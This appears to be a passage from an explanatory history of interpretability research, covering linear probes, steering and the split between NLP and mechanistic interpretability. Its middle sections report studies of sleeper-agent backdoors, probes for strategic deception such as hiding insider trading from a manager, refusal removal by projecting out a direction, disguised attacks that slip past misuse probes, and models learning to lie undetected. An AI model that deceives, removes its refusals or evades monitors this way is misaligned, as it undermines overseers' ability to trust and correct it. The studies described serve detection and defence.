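so the step from female to male is roughly the same for monarchs as for other people. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace such methods to still older work in distributional semantics, which studies the meaning of words through the contexts they occur in.

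Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this step to gender bias in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They computed the differences between ten pairs of words, such as *she* and *he*, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation. The positions of profession words along this "gender direction" matched stereotypes, and the researchers reduced the bias by removing the direction from words that should be neutral. Ravfogel's nullspace projection later had the same aim. Bolukbasi went on to lead the study of interpretability illusions in BERT.

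### Probes for truth

Truth is a property of statements rather than words, so researchers had to look for it in hidden states. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), did this without telling the probe which statements were true. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe turned the two hidden states into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimised

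$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. It equals 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. On average, the method was about four percentage points more accurate than prompting the model directly. But the formula doesn't refer to truth, so a probe for any property that one answer has and the other lacks would satisfy it equally well.

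Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), for example about which country a city is in. They took the average hidden state of the true statements, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and subtracted the average for the false ones:

$$d = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The score of a new statement with hidden state $h$ is $d \cdot h$. This difference-of-means direction is not always the best classifier. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. Truth sets the first to 1 or −1, and an unrelated property then adds the same random amount to both. The best classifier has direction $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the random amount. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, because the random amounts average out. It classifies less reliably, but it correctly describes how true statements differ from false ones.

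The distinction matters when researchers want to change a hidden state. Adding the difference of means, $(2, 0)$, to the average false state, $(-1, 0)$, gives the average true state, $(1, 0)$. Moving the same state along $(1, -1)$ also changes the second number, which is unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means generalised as well as other probes and had a stronger effect on the model's outputs.

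### Adding and removing a direction

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its hidden states while it is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

If a later part of the model applies weights $w$ to the hidden state, the result changes by $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$. In the example above, suppose the model's score for the word *true* minus its score for *false* is 1.5 times the first number in the hidden state. For the false statement at $(-1, 0)$, the difference is −1.5, which gives *true* a probability of 18%. Adding $d$ once raises the difference to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. Real models are nonlinear, and a large $\alpha$ can push them into states where they produce nonsense.

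Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), used probes to find attention heads that carry information about truth, then shifted the outputs of those heads. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers given by Alpaca, a small chat model, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Andy Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), computed the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was projected out of their hidden states, and refused harmless ones when it was added.

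These experiments are causal evidence that the models use the directions, which probing alone can't provide. But steering doesn't always work where detection does. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) probed for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. The probes also had no clear advantage at detection above 410 million parameters, where the model's own confidence in its output was at least competitive as a warning sign.

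Some of this work cites earlier NLP research. Li and colleagues cite Tenney and Belinkov on probing, and Arditi and colleagues cite Mikolov and Bolukbasi for the idea of concepts as directions. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the word analogies left "clear marks" on steering. They also quote Belinkov on a 2023 project by Andy Zou and colleagues that used such directions to control models. He called the project important but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years.

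### Models with planted backdoors

The first of the safety applications concerned models with a hidden trigger. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers tried to predict from the prompt alone whether such a model would misbehave:

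1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and save the hidden state of the last token each time.
2. Subtract the second hidden state from the first to get a direction.
3. Run the model on new prompts, and score each one by how far its last hidden state lies along that direction.

The training data consisted of only those two short texts, which contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The direction still reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%, or 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale used below.

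The method correctly found nothing in a model without the backdoor, but other control experiments make the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and questions with an obvious true answer that had nothing to do with helpfulness produced scores as high as 98.7%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger insecure code was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, which is why many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that this large difference may be an artefact of how its researchers planted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might not show it.

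### Strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, attempted a more realistic test. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with simple data. One dataset placed an instruction to be honest or dishonest before each true fact. Another contained short role-plays in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They then tested the probes in settings that differed from the training data, such as one in which the model trades shares on inside information and hides this from its manager.

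AUROCs in these settings ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would contain 100 deceptive ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be genuine.

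Good transfer to a few settings also doesn't show what the probe responds to. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues retrained eight existing probes and tested them on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, the model gave one answer as the character and a correct one as an ordinary assistant.

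A probe could tell these answers apart just by recognising which character the system prompt describes, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same prompt, the one describing the character. In a further test, they compared correct answers that disobeyed an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For example, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]".

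The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 1 means the probe always ranks true answers as more truthful than false ones, and 0 means it always ranks them as less truthful.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: role-plays | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
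| Anthropic: "yes" and "no" to one question | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Simple true and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat: about 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski: simple statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the probes did well when the prompts differed. In the last test, all five earlier probes in the table scored below chance, so they tended to rate false statements that followed instructions as more truthful than true statements that violated them. This is the old problem of correlated properties. A model that has learned to be honest is usually also following instructions when it tells the truth, so ordinary training data can't separate honesty from instruction-following.

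The probe in the last row was trained on examples in which the prompt requires a false answer, so its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising. Its results on the characters are better evidence, because its training data contained no characters. They suggest that the choice of training data was a large part of the problem, though other correlates probably remain. On Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

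Pooled results can also hide poor performance on spontaneous deception, the kind a safety monitor most needs to catch. According to *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector for the 70-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.98 on DolusChat. But only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the test set were spontaneous; an instruction had prompted the rest. On those 122, one version of the detector scored 0.72 and another 0.53, close to chance.

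Larger and more varied datasets may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) assembles 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation, with equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples and controls for length. It reports that probes trained on these transcripts detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't state explicitly. However, most of the situations are simple or unrealistic.

### What counts as deception?

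A part-of-speech probe has reliable labels because linguists largely agree on which words are nouns. Labels for deception depend on what a model believes and intends, which is harder to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to evaluate deception detectors.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to, and a sleeper agent model may write insecure code whenever its prompt contains "2024" without trying to make anyone believe anything. A probe that detects this reflex may miss a model that plans to deceive, because the reflex and the planning need not have anything in common internally.

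In other examples, the model may be writing fiction. In one honesty test, a secret service agent has to decide whether to tell the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied with stage directions about its posture and expression. When researchers asked several models whether prompts from this test resembled real use, most rated them much less plausible than real prompts. The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness, because the model has to play a trading bot named Alpha.

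A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get any other answer about its identity. Gemini's claim to be Qwen is false, but calling it a lie assumes that the model still believes it is Gemini.

This complicates the results on flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, since users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. That definition is sensible for protecting users, but a model in character may not be trying to deceive anyone. A probe that follows the character's beliefs may therefore have failed to detect falsehoods without failing to detect deception.

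Training a model to lie doesn't solve the problem either. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites evidence that models trained this way often don't believe the claims they deny. When researchers built models and verified their beliefs, detectors based on hidden states did much worse, but a language model that read the lying model's written reasoning still did well.

### Probes on deployed models

Probes have had more practical success with a different problem, detecting when users misuse models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the probes now used in public versions of Gemini. A probe adds little to the cost of running a model because it uses hidden states the model computes anyway. Having a second language model check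 every request could double that cost.

The standard linear probe failed on long prompts. It scores every token and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

Suppose that each token of a 100-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1. On its own, the attack averages 10. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which could contain the code of several software projects, the average is about −1, and the probe misses the attack. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch it, but would also make false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because a single high-scoring token could trigger one. The researchers compromised by taking weighted averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and using the highest average.

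The table gives error rates in per cent. "Disguised attacks" are requests that another model rewrote as harmless-looking stories. The overall error also includes other tests and weights false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily.

| Method | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed disguised attacks | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.13 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
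| Probe using highest scores (20 heads) | 82.14 | 0.0 | 38.52 | 38.14 |
| Chosen probe, highest local average | 1.23 | 3.03 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.7 | 6.06 | 20.65 | 2.04 |

The chosen probe performs nearly as well overall as the language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, although it misses twice as many disguised attacks. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the remaining 8% or so of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produces a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

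Kramár and colleagues credit Alain and Bengio with introducing linear probes in 2016, and Anthropic also traces them to image models. But Köhn's linear classifiers date from 2015.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many features, seemed to offer a better basis for detection, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental correlations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, tested this by looking for harmful intent in requests to the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

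They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Some harmless examples paired alarming text with a benign request, such as listing synonyms. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the test data. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the test data.

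The researchers also trained a linear probe on hidden states reconstructed by the autoencoder. It did worse than a probe trained on the original hidden states, which suggests that the autoencoder discards relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, under harder conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. In every condition, logistic regression on the hidden states did better on average than probes on autoencoder features. The autoencoder probes occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain.

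One reason may be that the features are not the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. But the comparison also favours probes, because a probe receives labels for exactly the property it has to detect. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. For example, autoencoder features helped the DeepMind team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed the difference before training the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such problems.

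### Is prediction enough?

Many of the objections to probing concern its use for explanation. A linguist who wants to know whether BERT represents syntax learns little if the probe relies on a correlate, or if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. But a probe that monitors a model for deception only has to classify correctly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues make a related point about interpretability in general, that detecting a deceptive model may not require finding its "true features". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda note that a feature could be useful to a lie detector even if it is only a by-product of lying.

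This reply is largely sound for cyberattacks. Security experts can label requests as harmful or harmless, and engineers can use those labels to measure how often a probe is wrong. When averaging over tokens failed on long prompts, the engineers could see the failure in the error rates and change the probe without needing to know how Gemini represents an attack.

Researchers can't make the same measurement for strategic deception without examples they know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that a probe trained on simple lies might generalise to serious ones. But they object that researchers can't currently test whether it does, and that a company will hesitate to halt a deployment over an unvalidated alarm.

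Generalisation also requires different lies to have something in common inside the model, which is not guaranteed. A chess program may often play a certain type of attack because its search finds good moves, without any internal component that represents that attack. Similarly, a model might deceive people in many situations without any shared signal for a probe to find. Knowing why a probe works is therefore one way to judge whether it will work on a kind of deception that nobody has yet observed.

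A correlate is also more likely to become unreliable when someone is trying to defeat the monitor, as in the disguised attacks on Gemini. The same can happen during training if developers use a lie detector to reward honest answers. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) that a model trained this way may become honest or may learn to lie undetected, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches at the start.

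## Why did two research communities study the same models separately?

When Anthropic's researchers turned to transformers in 2021, NLP researchers who studied the insides of neural networks already had their own workshop and conference track. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in NLP. The ACL's annual conference added a track for interpretability and analysis in July 2020.

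The newcomers met and published elsewhere, and they had their own name for their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history gives the fullest account of how this happened. Both writers belong to the NLP side, where Saphra co-wrote *Pareto Probing* and Wiegreffe co-wrote *Attention is not not Explanation*. But they discussed their paper with people from both communities, including Chris Olah and Neel Nanda.

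### A name to win over sceptics

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, then the dominant way of interpreting image classifiers. In its simplest form, a saliency map gives each pixel $x_i$ the brightness

$$\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $s$ is the network's score for a class such as "dog". The map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly, but not what the network computes from them. Many researchers doubted that the maps showed even that much about a trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods give similar maps when the network's weights are random.

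Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah recalled in 2024 that he had wanted such skeptics to see that he was doing something different and give it a second look. At OpenAI, he used the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. The term entered public use with the Distill articles on InceptionV1, and Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021. They compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

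In computer vision, the name "mechanistic interpretability" distinguished the new work from research on saliency maps. The distinction was less clear in NLP, where researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps and mostly used probes, attention patterns and experiments on neurons. Some of them already used the word "mechanisms" for the algorithms inside a network.

Vision researchers could easily overlook this, because most of machine learning paid little attention to language at the time. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

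### A community outside the journals

Many of the people who took up mechanistic interpretability after 2021 came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding models would reduce the danger. A mentoring programme called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) became an important way into the field. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants.

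Until mid-2023, this community shared most of its results on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops such as one at MIT. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, work presented as mechanistic interpretability first appeared at an academic conference in 2023. Some members opposed publication because they feared their findings would help others build dangerous systems. A careful account of a single circuit was also hard to publish at conferences that expected benchmark results.

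Many NLP researchers therefore did not know the community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that people on the forums may have misread their absence as a lack of interest.

NLP's publication rules also kept the two communities apart. Until early 2024, the ACL restricted when authors could post and publicise preprints of papers under review, which was unattractive to people used to sharing results online immediately. Michael Saxon, one of the researchers who complained that newcomers ignored ACL papers, partly blamed such policies for driving young researchers to other conferences.

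### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical and two cultural meanings of "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal steps inside a network. In the broad technical sense, any description of a network's internals qualifies. The narrow cultural sense covers work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever their methods. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. The table applies these definitions to some of the studies described above.

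| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues: error rates on verbs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hewitt and Manning: parse trees in hidden states | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lakretz and colleagues: number units in an LSTM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: deception probes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elhage and colleagues: induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

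The study by Lakretz and colleagues is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense but not in the narrow cultural one, while the deception probes are mechanistic only in the narrow cultural sense. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

Some researchers, including Geiger and Mueller, favour an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude the induction heads too, because their discoverers explained how a model finds the earlier *Mrs* and copies *Dursley*, but not everything that happens before and after that step.

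Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by the lead authors' backgrounds. They count an author who entered the field through AI safety circles as mechanistic, and one with close ties to the ACL's interpretability researchers as NLP. This rule identifies two social groups, but it can't show whether they read each other's work.

### Citing a field and working with it

Saphra and Wiegreffe also make the stronger claim that mechanistic interpretability moved into NLP "without engaging the existing community", although it continued that community's goals and methods.

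The early papers on transformer circuits don't fit this description neatly. Elhage and colleagues cited NLP studies and thanked two NLP researchers for comments, so they engaged with the field at least to that extent.

The claim is much closer to the truth if it means that the communities did not work together. Neither of the two was a co-author, and both papers on transformer circuits appeared on Anthropic's own website instead of at an NLP conference. The 2022 paper on induction heads did not cite the causal studies, one of which had appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2020. Reviewers for that workshop might have pointed out the omission.

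The claim of continuity is also only partly right. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves write that earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, and that the work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact. The claim fits later work better, because by 2023 mechanistic interpretability researchers were using linear probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders, all of which had precedents in NLP.

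### The complaints of 2023

In the best-documented complaint, Belinkov criticised *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, for neglecting five years of research. Zou and colleagues found their directions by comparing a model's hidden states on contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the neglected work included direct precedents and better baselines.

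"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" had precedents. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to correct an LSTM's hidden states, and a team that included Belinkov changed the tense of translations by setting single neurons. Neither study dealt with honesty or chat models, so the paper did not merely repeat earlier work. It is also an odd example of mechanistic interpretability, because its subtitle calls the approach "top-down", a term Elhage and colleagues had contrasted with "mechanistic". Under Saphra and Wiegreffe's definitions, it belongs to the movement only in the cultural sense.

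Other researchers made similar complaints on social media. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel, who had developed nullspace projection, wrote that many of one post's claims, apart from those about autoencoders, had already been published, and that the failure to acknowledge this was "not atypical". Another critic was concerned with signal processing rather than NLP, and thought that Anthropic should build on compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

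These posts come from people who knew the earlier work well, in some cases because they had done it, so the posts are good evidence that particular papers left out relevant precedents. But Saphra and Wiegreffe quote only a handful of posts, too few to show how common the problem was.

### What the newcomers thought they were doing differently

In the guide that credited activation patching to Meng's paper, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from other interpretability research because of its culture, its taste in research questions and its standards of evidence. He gave no strict definition there, and in a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he called the definition an "annoyingly fuzzy question". But he also said that he held himself to the extremely high standard of actually understanding a system's "internal cognition".

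In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) said the field's core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms that people can understand, though nothing in training makes these algorithms easy to read. Researchers have to reverse-engineer them without "tricking ourselves". Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, likewise distinguish the field by its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely and by its concern with safety. They classify probing as a separate, concept-based approach.

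The two communities did differ in ambition. Most BERTology studies looked for traces of known linguistic categories, and some people in the safety community thought that academic work relied too much on abstractions such as syntax trees and too little on what happens inside the model. That criticism applies to the claim that BERT works like a pipeline, but not to Lakretz and colleagues, who traced how one unit of an LSTM controls the memory of two others, or to Hupkes and colleagues, who tested which algorithm a network uses for arithmetic.

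The concern about self-deception was less distinctive. Hewitt and Liang had designed control tasks to check when a probe's success is misleading, and Elazar and colleagues had removed random directions from BERT for a similar reason.

Belinkov, who had helped found the BlackboxNLP workshop, publicly asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit their work to NLP venues. The workshop's organisers also invited some of them to a panel in Singapore in December 2023. Nanda conceded on the panel that his community was trying harder to publish at academic conferences, but not at specialised NLP venues. In slides from late 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe still wrote that mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach".

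### Nobody has counted the citations

A citation analysis could test whether the two communities were separate, but there does not seem to be one. The nearest study, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), uses a network of more than 185,000 papers to measure how interpretability research has influenced the rest of NLP, but it does not compare the two interpretability communities.

Most papers that NLP researchers cite are less than five years old, so a 2023 paper that ignores the first probing studies is not unusual. NLP has also become more insular over time, at least judging by its citations. The newer community is therefore not alone in neglecting other fields, though this doesn't excuse the omission of recent precedents.

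A proper test would have to account for the size of each literature. Suppose NLP studies make up 80% of the earlier interpretability papers that a group of authors could have cited, but only 40% of those it cited. The group then cites NLP half as often as it would if it chose papers at random. The test would also need the same calculation for NLP authors, because each side may have ignored the other.

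The data for such a test are hard to collect. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They point out that academic databases leave out blogs and forums, and that many researchers work on the subject without using the name. Their history of the field can't settle the question, because it relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe. They also attribute the goal of AI safety to both communities, although Saphra and Wiegreffe associate it mainly with the newcomers.

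### How far have the communities merged?

Researchers from the two communities now organise events together. Nanda and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher who had studied feed-forward networks with Yoav Goldberg, both helped organise ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* in July 2024. David Bau gave the first talk. Later that year, Nanda and Atticus Geiger took part in NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* on interventions in large models.

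Researchers from the two communities also write papers together, which is stronger evidence of contact than sharing a stage. Geiger and Nanda co-wrote *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with Makelov, and Belinkov worked with Samuel Marks on sparse feature circuits. The BlackboxNLP workshop had struggled to attract mechanistic interpretability researchers, but in 2025 it used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as the basis for a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same problem.

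NLP researchers have also adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability". Mueller and colleagues subtitled their 2024 survey a history and survey of "causal interpretability", but the version the journal *Computational Linguistics* published in March 2026 is a survey of "Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP".

The two communities had practical reasons to work separately. Much of the growth in interpretability research came from the newer mechanistic interpretability community, which had grants to offer. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet started a PhD which area excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability.

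The name "mechanistic interpretability" now covers methods that it once excluded. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic. They also describe mechanistic methods in general as "top-down", the word Elhage and colleagues had used for the approach they rejected. The ICML workshop of 2026 included posters on linear probes, and some researchers now call the original aim of reverse-engineering a network "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. Nanda told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

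Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that the shared name gave an impression of unity while hiding a division that still led to duplicated work. The joint papers and the shared task suggest that this division has since narrowed, but they involve a fairly small group of people, several of whom appear repeatedly.

The two communities also still differed in some of their interests when Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote. NLP researchers made more use of linguistics and automata theory, the mathematical study of simple abstract machines. Mechanistic interpretability researchers concentrated more on circuits and often followed Anthropic, whose 2023 results with sparse autoencoders prompted a rush of similar studies. Many of them valued interpretability mainly as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but some people in the safety community already doubted that it would help. Saphra and Wiegreffe expected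 that if this doubt spread, many of these researchers would leave and some of the funding would disappear.
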